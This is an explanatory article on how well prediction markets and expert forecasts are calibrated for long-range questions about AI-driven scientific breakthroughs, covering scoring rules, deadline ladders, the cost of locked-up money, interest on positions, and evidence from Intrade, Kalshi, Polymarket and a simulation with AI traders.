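# How well calibrated are prediction markets and expert forecasts on long-range questions about scientific breakthroughs by AI?

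## What does it mean for a long-range forecast about AI to be well calibrated?

Prediction markets and expert forecasts can give probabilities for achievements by AI years before the outcome is known, such as an AI system winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, proving a famous conjecture, or finding a drug that works in patients. Forecasters are well calibrated if their probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about 20% of the events they give a 20% chance happen.

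Until recently, nobody could check the forecasts about AI and science because nearly all their deadlines were still ahead. That has begun to change. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) dates the first gold-medal scores by AI systems at the Olympiad to July 2025. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859.

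### Where the probabilities come from

The basic instrument of a prediction market is the binary contract, which pays $1 if a stated event happens by its deadline and nothing otherwise. Its price is commonly read as a probability. According to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026), a contract that trades at 60 cents suggests a 60% chance of the event. The report limits this reading to liquid markets, which have enough buyers and sellers for anyone to trade near the quoted price.

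Kalshi and Polymarket dominate real-money trading on these questions. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, oversees Kalshi, where sports reportedly make up more than 85% of volume and science is a small part of the business. Polymarket runs on a blockchain and lets people trade worldwide under pseudonyms. It normally displays the midpoint between the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell, and its documentation presents prices under the heading "Prices Are Probabilities". With a buyer at 34 cents and a seller at 40, the site displays 37%, even though nobody may be able to trade at that price. If the gap exceeds ten cents, the site shows the price of the last trade instead, which may be old for a rarely traded contract on the 2030s.

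Manifold gives each new user 1,000 units of a play currency called mana, which nobody can turn into cash. Any user can write a question and normally decides how it resolves, though moderators step in on rare occasions. An automated market maker (a formula that always quotes a price) takes the other side of a trade when no person will. The site also lends users mana against their open positions, so a bet that takes ten years to settle ties up less of their mana.

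Metaculus members enter a probability or a range of dates instead of trading, and the site combines their forecasts into a "Community Prediction", a time-weighted median. As Metaculus explains in *Less Noise, More Truth*, its forecasters stake no money and compete for leaderboard places, medals and some cash prizes.

In expert panels and surveys, researchers choose the respondents, who may be mathematicians, AI researchers or superforecasters (people selected for high measured accuracy in earlier tournaments), and ask them for probabilities or dates. Respondents often explain their reasoning, which a market price doesn't show. But a survey answer stays fixed once given, while a market price can change the next day.

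### What counts as a breakthrough by AI

Much of the argument over the phrase "scientific breakthroughs by AI" is about the word "by". *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) ranks systems on six levels of autonomy. Level 0 is an ordinary calculating tool. At level 3, a system chooses and runs experiments within a question that people have set. At level 5, it finds important problems and pursues them with no human in the discovery process. A level 3 system may still make a more important discovery than a level 5 system, because the levels don't measure the merit of the results.

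In April 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* found no generally accepted case of an AI making a mathematical discovery on its own, outside narrow computational searches. It also noted that a sceptic could credit every joint result to humans using a tool. The first point now looks outdated. Liu credits Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent, with a paper produced without human intervention in February 2026, and an OpenAI model disproved a well-known geometric conjecture of Paul Erdős in May. The sceptic's point is harder to rebut, since a mathematician worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis.

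Liu also separates important results from competition wins and "low-hanging" Erdős problems, some of which turned out to have published solutions already. Results on the same famous problem can differ in importance too. In September 2026, OpenAI released a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Liu considers this forced version much easier and less interesting than the unforced one, for which Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster posted a heavily AI-assisted proof in November.

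A usable definition of a scientific breakthrough by AI is a result that specialists already considered an important open target, and for which an AI system supplied the decisive argument, design or candidate, even if people chose the problem and steered the work. Winning Olympiad gold doesn't meet this definition because the problems had known answers. It still belongs in any test of forecasters, because they gave probabilities for it years ahead and the question has been resolved.

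The platforms' own questions are often narrower. One Manifold question requires the AI to produce the complete logical argument without new mathematical insights from people. Manifold's *Will some Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI before 2032?* requires only that the AI be the "principal solver", so the same proof could satisfy one question but not the other.

### Calibration and accuracy

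Suppose that 20 of 100 questions will resolve Yes. A forecaster who answers 20% to all of them is perfectly calibrated but has no idea which 20 they are. A second forecaster, who gives 90% to exactly those 20 and 10% to the rest, is poorly calibrated, because the "90%" events always happen and the "10%" events never do. Most people would still prefer the advice of the second forecaster, whose forecasts perfectly separate likely events from unlikely ones.

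Real markets show the same split. Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite–Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, studied contracts on the day's highest temperature in ten cities. Overall accuracy improved steadily as the warmest hour approached, but contracts priced between 75 and 95 cents became badly overpriced. Six hours ahead, they won about ten percentage points less often than their prices implied. So a good average score does not guarantee that contracts at a particular price will win as often as that price implies.

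Forecasters use two scores that reward calibration and the ability to discriminate together. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting Yes as 1 and No as 0. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Its best value is 0, and it falls without limit as a forecaster becomes more confident in the wrong answer. Take two forecasters who both thought an event unlikely:

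| Probability given | Brier, event happens | Log, event happens | Brier, it does not | Log, it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 0.955 | −3.77 | 0.0005 | −0.02 |
| 8.6% | 0.835 | −2.45 | 0.007 | −0.09 |

If the event happens, forecasts of 2.3% and 8.6% both get bad Brier scores, only 0.12 apart. The log score separates them more sharply because it responds to the ratio of the two probabilities, and 8.6% is almost four times 2.3%. If the event does not happen, the 2.3% forecast scores slightly better on both measures. Neither outcome would show whether 2.3% was a bad forecast, because an event with a true chance of 2.3% still happens about once in 43 tries, and calibration is a property of many forecasts taken together.

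Both scores are "proper", which means that forecasters get the best score on average by stating what they believe. Not every scoring rule has this property. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule that scores forecasters by the probability they gave to the actual outcome. When they forecast whether a fair die will land on six, the honest answer of 17% scores 0.72 on average, while a dishonest 5% scores 0.80. Under the log score, the honest answer has the better average, at −0.45 against −0.54.

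Published Brier scores are directly comparable only if they use the same convention. Qiu and Qiu sum the squared errors over every possible outcome, which doubles the score on a yes-or-no question, turning 0.955 into 1.91. Metaculus accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%, so that no single forecast can receive an infinite penalty.

### Deadlines, dates and hazards

Long-range questions come in two forms. The first asks "will it happen by year X?". When an exchange lists the same event with several deadlines, the contracts make up a deadline ladder. Imagine that, at the start of 2027, contracts on the proof of some conjecture trade at these prices:

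| Rung | Price | Added by the year | Hazard in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2028 | 10 cents | 10 points | 10% |
| Before 2029 | 28 cents | 18 points | 18/90 = 20% |
| Before 2030 | 46 cents | 18 points | 18/72 = 25% |

The hazard is the probability that the event happens in a given period if it has not happened before then. In this example, 2028 and 2029 each add 18 points to the cumulative probability, but the hazard rises because the conjecture is less likely to still be open by 2029. A contract with a later deadline should never cost less than one with an earlier deadline. If it did, a trader could buy Yes on the later deadline and No on the earlier one for less than a dollar in total, and at least one would always pay a dollar.

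Prices for successive deadlines are less regular in real markets. Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* relays Kalshi contracts on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. The contracts pay when the institute announces an award, whether a person or an AI found the proof. In June 2026 the prices were 3% for an award before 2027, 13% before 2028, 33% before 2029 and 38% before 2030. The implied chance of an award in a given year if none has come earlier (the hazard) is about 10% for 2027, 23% for 2028 and 7% for 2029. Perhaps traders had a reason to single out 2028, but it is at least as likely that few people were checking the prices against one another.

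In the second form, the question is "in what year?". An answer in effect gives a probability that the event will happen by each date, and the median is the date by which the forecaster gives it a 50% chance. One such question is Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) of a Millennium Prize Problem. In June 2026 it had a median of December 2035, from only 17 forecasters. Their distribution put 26.5% before 2030, 75% before August 2045 and 7.3% after the start of 2070.

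A median gives the probability for only one deadline, so estimating the probability for other deadlines requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution. The simplest is a constant hazard, meaning that the event is equally likely to happen in each year if it hasn't happened already. A 50% chance between June 2026 and December 2035 works out to about 7% a year. That implies a 23% chance before 2030 and 75% before August 2045, both close to the forecasters' answers, and 4% after 2070, which is rather lower than theirs. The assumption fits these forecasts fairly well, but it would fit poorly for someone who expects nothing for five years and then a rapid rise in probability.

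A forecast's headline date may not be its median. In July 2025, Manifold's *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* displayed March 2034. Its bins stood at 31% for 2025–2029, 33% for 2030–2034, and 18%, 10% and 9% for the later periods up to 2050. Their median falls around the end of 2032. March 2034 is roughly their mean, which the long tail of late dates pulls later. No bin covers "after 2050" or "never". Traders on the yes-or-no version, Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?*, also gave 31%, so the two forms agreed in this case. But the two forms resolve differently, because a deadline question can resolve Yes early but No only at the end, which makes unfinished questions awkward to score.

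### When a price can be read as a probability

The economist Charles Manski objected that nobody had shown why a price should equal traders' average belief. *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2005) models traders who care only about expected winnings and have fixed budgets. Each trader spends the whole budget on Yes if their belief is above the price, and on No if it is below. If Yes costs 33 cents, a dollar buys about three Yes contracts or one and a half No contracts. The numbers of Yes and No contracts must match, so traders must spend twice as much on No. If budgets are unrelated to beliefs, this means only a third of traders think the chance is above 33%. The price is then the 67th percentile of beliefs, not necessarily the average. Manski shows that for a price B, the average belief can be anywhere between B² and 2B − B².

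At 50 cents, that range of possible average beliefs runs from 25% to 75%. It narrows near 0 or 1, and Manski calls such prices very informative, which is true in percentage points. But a contract at 3 cents, a common price for a distant breakthrough, is compatible with an average belief anywhere from 0.09% to 5.9%. The top of that range is about 65 times the bottom, and the log score penalizes errors by ratio.

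Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that real traders do not stake everything on a slight disagreement. They gave traders logarithmic utility, under which an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has more. A trader with wealth y and belief q who faces a price π then buys y(q − π)/(π(1 − π)) contracts, with a negative number meaning a sale. Demand rises linearly with belief, so the price at which purchases equal sales is the average belief, weighted by wealth. When they simulated other attitudes to risk, with beliefs spread over ten percentage points, prices usually stayed within about one point of the average. They called Manski's case the worst case, which seems right because it fitted their data on the beliefs of football forecasters poorly.

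They acknowledge that their reassurance weakens for prices near $0 or $1, when beliefs are widely dispersed or something constrains trading volume. Those conditions describe a contract on an AI breakthrough ten years away fairly well. For instance, the 17 Metaculus forecasters had a lower quartile before 2030 and an upper quartile in 2045.

Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) answered Manski more bluntly, asking who had ever said that the price was the average belief and arguing that it only has to predict well. This seems right, and it makes the question empirical, because calibration compares prices with outcomes, not opinions. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) compared the two using 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that the same price corresponded to different probabilities in different settings. For example, a political contract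 priced at 70 cents a week before resolution had a roughly 83% chance of paying out.

A price is safest to read as a probability when the market is liquid and similar contracts, at a similar distance from their deadlines, have paid out about as often as their prices implied. Le's longest time category includes all contracts more than a month from closing, so it offers little guidance on a contract for 2035. Such a contract also ties up the buyer's money for years, so traders who agree on the chance of a breakthrough may still refuse to pay a price equal to that probability.

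## How does locking up money for years distort a price?

Anyone who buys a contract on a breakthrough by 2031 gives up what the money could have earned elsewhere, which is the opportunity cost. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, gives the example of a trader who sees a contract at 50 cents and thinks the true chance is 60%. The expected profit is 10 cents, or 20% of the stake, whenever the contract settles. That is an excellent return if the contract settles tomorrow, but over five years a bond paying 4% a year would earn slightly more, with far less risk. So the trader may not act to correct the price, even though they are sure it is wrong.

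### The no-trade band

Suppose a trader is risk-neutral, meaning they care only about expected winnings. They believe the event has probability q, and they could earn a yearly return r elsewhere. The contract settles in T years and pays no interest.

A Yes contract costs p today. The same money invested elsewhere would grow to p(1 + r)^T, while the contract pays q on average. So the trader buys Yes only if

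p < q/(1 + r)^T

A No contract costs 1 − p and pays 1 − q on average. The same comparison shows that the trader buys No only if

p > 1 − (1 − q)/(1 + r)^T

The range between these two prices is the no-trade band, where the trader gains nothing by buying either side. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, proved the equivalent result for beliefs. At any given price, traders whose beliefs are close enough to that price stay out of the market.

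Suppose that q is 5%, r is 5% and T is five years. Money invested elsewhere would grow by a factor of 1.276, so the trader pays at most 0.05/1.276 = 3.9 cents for Yes. They pay at most 0.95/1.276 = 74.4 cents for No, which means that the Yes price must exceed 25.6 cents before they bet against the event. At any price from 3.9 to 25.6 cents, they do nothing. Other beliefs give these bands:

| Trader's belief | Buys Yes below | Buys No above |
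|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.9 cents | 25.6 cents |
| 20% | 15.7 cents | 37.3 cents |
| 50% | 39.2 cents | 60.8 cents |
| 80% | 62.7 cents | 84.3 cents |
| 95% | 74.4 cents | 96.1 cents |

The band is 21.6 cents wide in every row, but it is centred on the trader's belief only when that belief is 50%. For the trader who believes 5%, it extends about one cent below the belief and almost 21 cents above it, because betting against an unlikely event ties up nearly a dollar to win a few cents. If Yes trades at 10 cents, this trader thinks it costs twice what it should, but buying No at 90 cents for an expected payout of 95 cents returns only about 1.1% a year.

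Even a trader who is certain the event won't happen buys No only if Yes costs more than 21.6 cents. With ten years to wait, a trader who thinks the event has a 5% chance buys neither Yes nor No when Yes costs between 3.1 and 41.7 cents.

The distortion is slightly more lopsided for contracts on breakthroughs, because Yes pays as soon as the event happens while No pays only at the deadline. If the breakthrough is equally likely to come at any time in the five years, the trader can pay up to 4.4 cents for Yes instead of 3.9. The Yes price above which the trader would buy No stays at 25.6 cents.

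The same cost weakens the rule that a Yes contract with a later deadline should never be cheaper than one with an earlier deadline. A trader who buys Yes on the later deadline and No on the earlier one is sure to receive at least a dollar, but may have to wait until the earlier deadline. If that is three years away and the trader wants 5% a year, the two contracts together must cost no more than 86 cents, ignoring the chance that both pay. Smaller pricing errors can persist because the return from correcting them is too low.

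### Why prices drift toward 50%

If everybody believed the probability was 5%, nobody would trade inside the band, and a price displayed there would carry little information. When traders disagree, the band biases prices because the people who would normally bet against the optimists don't trade.

In a hypothetical market, 100 risk-neutral traders have $100 each. Ninety think the event has a 3% chance and ten think it has a 35% chance, so the average belief is 6.2%. If the contract settles tomorrow and everyone stakes their whole budget, as in Manski's model, the optimists spend $1,000 on Yes and the sceptics spend $9,000 on No. The numbers of Yes and No contracts are equal when Yes costs 10 cents.

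If the contract instead settles in five years and traders can earn 5% a year elsewhere, the sceptics won't buy No until Yes reaches 24 cents, while the optimists will pay up to 27 cents for Yes. The price therefore rises to 24 cents, although nobody has changed their mind about the event.

In *Long-Term Prediction Markets* (2012), Antweiler attributes the drift to the investment returns that traders forgo. In this account, traders enter only if they expect to gain more than they would from an outside investment, and below 50 cents, buying Yes puts less money at risk than buying No. Maresca illustrates this difference with an event whose probability is 20%. If Yes is two cents too cheap, buying it offers an expected return of 11%. If Yes is two cents too expensive, buying No offers less than 3%. At low prices, traders are therefore quicker to correct a price that is too low than one that is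 too high. Above 50 cents the reverse is true, so likely events end up too cheap.

Page and Clemen derived the same prediction from impatience. In their model, people value a future dollar less than a dollar today, for whatever reason, and otherwise behave as Manski assumed. The lopsided band alone does not move the price in this model. At a price of 5 cents, a slight preference for money now stops people from buying No over a range of beliefs 19 times as wide as the range for Yes. But a dollar buys only a nineteenth as many No contracts as Yes contracts, so the two effects cancel.

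In a market on an unlikely event, traders' beliefs typically cluster below the price, with a thinner tail of optimists above it. Locking up money therefore removes more demand for No than for Yes, and the price rises. Page and Clemen show that this holds for a wide class of belief distributions, including every symmetric one with a single peak. Their equations also imply that the distortion is tiny for short waits and at first grows roughly with the square of the time cost. They simulated markets of 10,000 traders, some risk-neutral and some risk-averse, and found the same distortion in all of them, with the largest effects near 0 and 1.

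The no-trade band has the same edges in both models if traders face the same rate. Outside the band, traders in Page and Clemen's main model stake everything, while those in Antweiler's model, which Maresca sets out in full, are risk-averse and stake more as their disagreement with the price grows.

The more important difference is what r stands for. If it is the return on an outside portfolio, the market's operator can cancel the cost by investing traders' money for them. Antweiler proposes a diversified portfolio that suits each trader's attitude to risk. If r is personal impatience, it may be far above any return an operator can offer. For example, someone who enjoys gambling loses the chance to bet the same money again and again.

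Page and Clemen also point out that the best traders may give up the most by locking up their money. A trader who makes 2% per trade earns more than 10% in five trades, and one long-dated contract can tie up the money needed for all five. This seems a serious problem for contracts on AI breakthroughs, because the people most able to correct a price for 2035 can often use the same skill on events that settle this week.

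Neither model easily explains very low or very high prices. Every trade needs someone on each side, so if everyone can earn 5% a year elsewhere, no five-year contract should trade below about 22 cents or above 78. Yet Page and Clemen observed trades below 5 cents and above 95 on the exchange Intrade, in contracts with a year or more left. They suggest that some of these traders liked gambling or wanted to influence public opinion. If so, the traders who care least about the return may set the price of a distant longshot. The drift may also be smaller than the theory implies, as Maresca found in a simulation with AI models as traders.

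### Older explanations of the same pattern

Unlikely outcomes tend to be priced too high and likely ones too low, a pattern called the favourite-longshot bias. Qiu and Qiu cite a 1977 analysis of more than 20,000 horse races in which bettors overrated outsiders and underrated favourites. A race is over in minutes, so the opportunity cost of locking up money can't explain the bias there.

One older explanation for overpriced longshots is that some people enjoy a small chance of a large win and knowingly pay more than it is worth. Another is that people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. In both cases the error comes from people who want to buy the longshot, while in the time-cost explanation it comes from people who may judge the probability accurately but don't want to bet against the longshot.

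Page and Clemen also describe "partition dependence", the habit of starting from equal probabilities for every listed outcome and adjusting too little. This could matter for questions about the year in which something will happen. Forecasters may lean toward 20% for each period if a site divides the future into five, and toward 10% if it uses ten.

The time left until settlement helps to separate these explanations. A taste for lotteries could distort the price of a contract that settles tomorrow, but the opportunity cost of locked-up money should shrink to zero as settlement approaches. In the weather markets that Qiu and Qiu studied, contracts under 10 cents were slightly too expensive 30 to 48 hours before the day's warmest hour. Two days of interest on a whole dollar at 5% a year is about 0.03 cents, much too little to explain the error. So opportunity cost probably adds to the older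 causes, and removing it wouldn't necessarily leave an unbiased price.

All these explanations imply that distant longshots are overpriced, so they don't explain a price that turns out far too low for an event most traders considered unlikely. But locking up money can lower the price of an event that traders consider likely. Someone who gives an AI system an 80% chance of proving a conjecture within five years should pay no more than about 63 cents in the example above, or slightly more if the proof might come early.

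### Interest on open positions

The simplest remedy is to pay traders interest while they wait. Kalshi began doing this on 10 October 2024, at 4.05% a year on both cash and open positions. The rate moves with the Federal Reserve's and was 3.50% in December 2026. According to Kalshi, users must be in the United States or its territories and keep an average monthly balance of at least $250 to qualify. The interest covers open positions across the exchange's prediction markets, so it should include contracts on science.

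Polymarket followed in September 2025 with a "Holding Reward". The rate is 4.00%, and Polymarket says the reward helps "keep long-term pricing accurate", but pays it only on selected markets. In March 2026 the list had 13 entries, including the 2028 US presidential election, a ceasefire in Ukraine and whether Vladimir Putin would leave office before 2027. None concerned AI or science. The company pays the reward from its own treasury and reserves the right to change the rate or limit the total.

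To see what interest does to the no-trade band, suppose that it adds 4% a year to whatever the contract eventually pays. The trader then gives up only the difference between 5% and 4%. Over five years, the factor of 1.276 falls to (1.05/1.04)^5 = 1.049. For a trader who believes 5%, the band shrinks to between 4.8 and 9.4 cents. Other rates give quite different results:

| Return available elsewhere | Interest on the position | Buys Yes below | Buys No above |
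|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 3.9 cents | 25.6 cents |
| 5% | 3.5% | 4.7 cents | 11.6 cents |
| 5% | 4% | 4.8 cents | 9.4 cents |
| 10% | None | 3.1 cents | 41.0 cents |
| 10% | 4% | 3.8 cents | 28.2 cents |

Paying interest works very well for a trader who would otherwise keep the money in a savings account. For a trader who expects 10% a year from shares, the band with interest is still wider than the saver's band without it. This is an argument for Antweiler's diversified portfolio over a bank rate, but the operator would then have to decide who bears the losses when markets fall.

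In the example of the 100 traders, 4% interest brings the price back from 24 cents to 10. With interest, the sceptics are willing to buy No whenever Yes costs more than 7.5 cents, so they return to the market before the price has risen. The price is still above the average belief of 6.2% because of Manski's assumption that everyone stakes their whole budget.

Interest also matters for Kalshi's contracts on the Millennium Prize Problems. In June 2026, with three and a half years to go, a contract on an award before 2030 cost 38 cents. Without interest on their positions, and with 5% a year available elsewhere, traders who put the probability between 26% and 45% had no reason to trade. With 3.5% annual interest, that range narrows to between 35% and 40%. It is therefore much safer to read the price as a probability when the exchange pays interest, at least as far as the cost of locking up money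 is concerned.

The calculation slightly overstates how much interest payments help, because both platforms pay interest on a position's current market value, not on the stake. In Maresca's example, a trader who buys 1,000 contracts at 50 cents has put in $500, but earns interest on only $250 if the price falls to 25 cents. Kalshi values positions at the last traded price and Polymarket at the midpoint between the bid and ask prices, and either can be misleading when few people trade.

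If the price stays flat for five years and the trader reinvests the interest at 4%, the band in the main example runs from 4.7 to 10.3 cents, so the difference is small. It could be larger for someone holding Yes on a breakthrough that fails to arrive, because the contract loses value as the deadline approaches and so earns less and less interest. A No contract gains value and earns more, so paying interest on market value somewhat favors the traders who would correct an overpriced longshot.

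### Loans and margin

Manifold relies on loans of mana instead. Bank interest rates don't matter to Manifold's users, but mana tied up until 2035 can't go into other bets. Suppose the site lent half the stake without interest and collected the debt at settlement, whatever the outcome. In the five-year example, a trader who could otherwise grow their mana by 5% a year would then have no reason to trade at prices between 4.4 and 16.5 cents. Loans are worth most to the people with the best other uses for their money, which is an advantage over paying everyone a fixed rate of interest.

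Real-money exchanges are moving toward something similar called margin trading, in which a trader deposits only part of the amount they could lose. Bloomberg Government's *Kalshi Secures License to Offer Margin Trading to Pros* (2026) reported in March that a Kalshi affiliate had obtained the licence, though Kalshi still needed the Commodity Futures Trading Commission to approve changes to its rules. A Polymarket affiliate applied for registration in July, according to The Block's *Polymarket files applications to offer regulated margin trading in US*.

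Margin would help most with No contracts on unlikely events, which tie up the most money, but it is also dangerous there. If a proof were announced, Yes could rise from 5 cents to nearly a dollar within minutes, long before the exchange could collect more money from everyone who had bet against it. In a May 2026 letter published by Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026), the signatories urged the Commission to prohibit margin trading on event contracts, particularly for retail customers.

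### Fees, platform risk and selling early

Fees widen the band on both sides. Polymarket's fees vary by subject, and it charges nothing on geopolitical and world-events markets. For its weather markets, Qiu and Qiu calculate the fee on each contract as 5% of the price multiplied by one minus the price. Without interest, such a fee would move the edges of the five-year band from 3.9 and 25.6 cents to about 3.7 and 26.5 cents. The change is small because the trader pays the fee once, whereas the opportunity cost builds up every year.

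Fees can still remove a thin profit or deepen a loss. Qiu and Qiu tested buying No against weather longshots. The strategy won 97.8% of the time but lost 0.13% of the money before fees and 0.23% after them. About 260 trades lost the whole stake, which cancelled the small profits on more than 11,600 winning trades.

A trader must also consider whether the platform will still be able to pay. In *The extent of price misalignment in prediction markets*, Rothschild and Pennock (2014) include currency risk and counterparty risk (the danger that whoever owes the money doesn't pay) among the costs that reduce a contract's value. Counterparty risk works much like a higher interest rate. If the platform has a 1% chance each year of failing and wiping out every position, the trader who believes the probability is 5% needs a Yes price above 29 cents before buying No, up from 25.6 cents without that risk.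 A one-week contract carries almost none of this risk.

All these calculations assume that traders hold their contracts until the question resolves, but they can usually sell earlier. Page and Clemen acknowledge that their model leaves out continuous trading. A trader who expects others to adopt their view within six months expects to wait only that long for a profit. Someone who buys No at 80 cents and sells it at 90 a year later has made 12.5%, even if the deadline is still four years away.

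But selling early requires a buyer at a good price. When Kalshi began paying interest, it promised that professional market makers would let people enter or leave its election markets at any time. A rarely traded contract on a mathematical conjecture may have a gap of several cents between the best offers to buy and sell, and that gap could wipe out most of the gain.

Waiting alone doesn't earn a worthwhile profit either. Suppose the trader who believes the probability is 5% buys No at the edge of the band, for 74.4 cents with five years left. If their belief stays the same and the Yes price follows the edge down, No will be worth 78.2 cents after a year. That is a 5% gain, the same as the money would have earned elsewhere. To earn more, the trader needs the Yes price to fall faster than the edge does, and other sceptics have just as little reason to push it down.

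Being able to sell early probably helps optimists more than sceptics. One impressive result from an AI laboratory can double the price of a 5-cent Yes contract overnight, letting its owner sell at a large profit. Sceptics rarely get such news, because evidence that a breakthrough isn't coming mostly builds up over years in which nothing happens. People may therefore buy Yes on a distant breakthrough hoping to sell after the next announcement, even if they doubt the breakthrough will happen by the deadline.

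## How accurate are prices and forecasts made years before the deadline?

Real prices lean toward 50% when settlement is months away, much as the theory predicts. There is very little evidence about prices several years from settlement, and hardly any of it concerns science.

### Intrade's prices

Page and Clemen tested their theory on 512,612 trades from Intrade, in 1,787 markets that opened between 2002 and 2007. Many of these markets depended on each other, such as those on rival candidates for one Senate seat, so they grouped them into 597 separate competitions. They then drew ten trades at random from each competition, which stopped the 2004 presidential election from swamping everything else, and compared prices with outcomes:

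| Price | Contracts that paid, all subjects | Contracts that paid, politics |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | 15.3% | 10.9% |
| 80 cents | 87.4% | 92.8% |

Unlikely events were too expensive and likely ones too cheap, especially in politics. Outside politics the bias was slight.

These figures cover all trades, whatever the time left. When Page and Clemen split the trades at 100 days before settlement, the earlier prices were more biased. They plot the results for those earlier trades but don't give a number for the bias. Maresca puts it at 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points for prices of 20 and 80 cents, but that range looks like a misreading. The 4.7 points is the bias at 20 cents across all horizons, and 10.9% is how often political contracts priced at 20 cents paid out.

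Traders could have profited from the bias. In the later half of the markets, buying every contract above 50 cents and selling every one below returned 9.55% on average. A trader who discounts future money at 25% would have gained nothing, which may be why the bias persisted. It persisted even though Intrade paid interest on balances above $20,000, perhaps because few traders had that much money on the site or because a bank rate was too low to motivate them.

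In the Intrade data, the average market lasted 205 days and the longest 649. Markets outside sports and politics, on subjects such as the economy and the Academy Awards, lasted 107 days at most. Nearly all the Intrade evidence on forecasts made long before the outcome therefore comes from elections and sports seasons.

### Extending the trend to two years

Page and Clemen also fitted a formula to the bias. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In the formula, the log-odds of the price are roughly the log-odds of the true probability multiplied by a number γ. If γ is 1, the price is right, and as γ falls toward 0, every price moves toward 50 cents. Their estimate of γ was 0.88 minus 0.001 for each day left. For an event with a true probability of 5%, that implies these prices:

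| Days left | γ | Price of a 5% event |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.85 | 8 cents |
| 100 | 0.78 | 9 cents |
| 365 | 0.515 | 18 cents |
| 730 | 0.15 | 39 cents |
| 1,000 | −0.12 | 59 cents |

At two years the bias is 34 points, and Maresca calls biases above 30 points implausible. After about 880 days γ turns negative, so a contract on an event with a 5% chance would cost more than one on an event with a 95% chance.

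The problem is that the formula extends a straight line past the end of the data. Rounding makes this worse, since a published value of 0.001 could be anything from 0.0005 to 0.0015, which puts the two-year price of a 5% event anywhere from 18 to 65 cents. The formula supports the claim that bias grows over the first year or so, but it is useless for a contract with a 2030 deadline.

### Maresca's simulated traders

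In real markets, distant events differ from near ones in other ways besides the wait. To isolate the effect of the wait, Maresca simulated 400 markets, each with ten traders run by OpenAI's model GPT-5.2. Maresca gave each trader $10,000 and instructed half of them to have a high tolerance for risk and the other half a medium one. The event in each market had a true probability of either 5% or 95%. Traders weren't told this probability, but each saw the results of 200 random draws made with it.

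After ten rounds of trading, they divided their remaining cash between a safe investment earning about 4% a year and a risky one averaging 10%. The event settled after either four days or two years, and positions earned either no interest or the safe rate. Each of the four combinations had 100 markets:

| Wait and interest | Average error of final price | Wealth held in contracts | Gap between best offers |
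|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days, none | 2.0 points | 74.9% | 1.3 cents |
| 2 years, none | 2.8 points | 16.9% | 2.7 cents |
| 4 days, interest | 2.0 points | 74.4% | 1.1 cents |
| 2 years, interest | 2.1 points | 61.6% | 2.3 cents |

Without interest, the longer wait added 0.72 points to the error. Maresca had extended Antweiler's theory to these conditions and expected the wait to add about six points. Interest removed about 83% of the added error and raised the share of wealth in contracts from 17% to 62%.

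Interest had a much clearer effect on participation than on prices. It cut the added error by 0.60 points, but the uncertainty range is roughly 0.1 to 1.1 points. When Maresca averaged the error over all ten rounds, the benefit of interest was no longer statistically significant.

The bias among human traders may well be larger than in this simulation, because the simulated traders hardly disagreed. Each estimated the probability from 200 draws, and when the true probability is 5%, such an estimate is typically off by only 1.5 percentage points. In the theory, waiting raises the price of a longshot because sceptics leave while a few optimists stay, but the simulation had almost no optimists.

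The traders also seem to have partly ignored the return they could have earned elsewhere. Suppose Yes trades at 8 cents on an event with a 5% chance. Someone who buys No pays 92 cents for an average payout of 95, a gain of 3% over two years, when the safe investment paid 8%. If everyone had pursued the better return, it would be hard to explain why prices were this close to the true probabilities. Maresca argues that language models are, if anything, more rational than people in economic experiments, which should have made the bias larger. This calculation suggests instead that the traders were less than fully rational, which would have made the bias smaller.

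Maresca also suggests that much of the apparent mispricing in real long-dated markets is legitimate uncertainty. Such uncertainty would explain large errors but not poor calibration. Even traders who know very little are well calibrated if a fifth of their 20-cent contracts pay out, but on Intrade, fewer than a fifth did.

The simulation is therefore decent evidence that interest brings traders back to long-dated markets, and weak evidence that prices were nearly right without it.

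### Kalshi and Polymarket

Le's study of Kalshi and Polymarket is far larger than the Intrade one and finds the same lean toward 50%. It measures calibration with a slope, the number by which to multiply a price's log-odds to match the outcomes. A slope of 1 is perfect, and a slope above 1 means that prices were too close to 50 cents. These are the slopes for Kalshi, with the last column worked out from the slope alone:

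| Subject | Slope, 1–2 days left | Slope, over a month left | Implied chance at 20 cents, over a month left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.52 | 1.73 | 8% |
| Sports | 1.08 | 1.74 | 8% |
| Weather | 0.97 | 1.37 | 13% |
| Crypto | 1.21 | 1.36 | 13% |
| Finance | 0.82 | 1.20 | 16% |
| Entertainment | 0.84 | 0.96 | 21% |

The slope is higher for the longer wait in all six subjects, but the size of the bias varies widely between subjects. A 20-cent contract on an election more than a month away should probably have been priced at 8 cents, while one on an entertainment award was priced about right.

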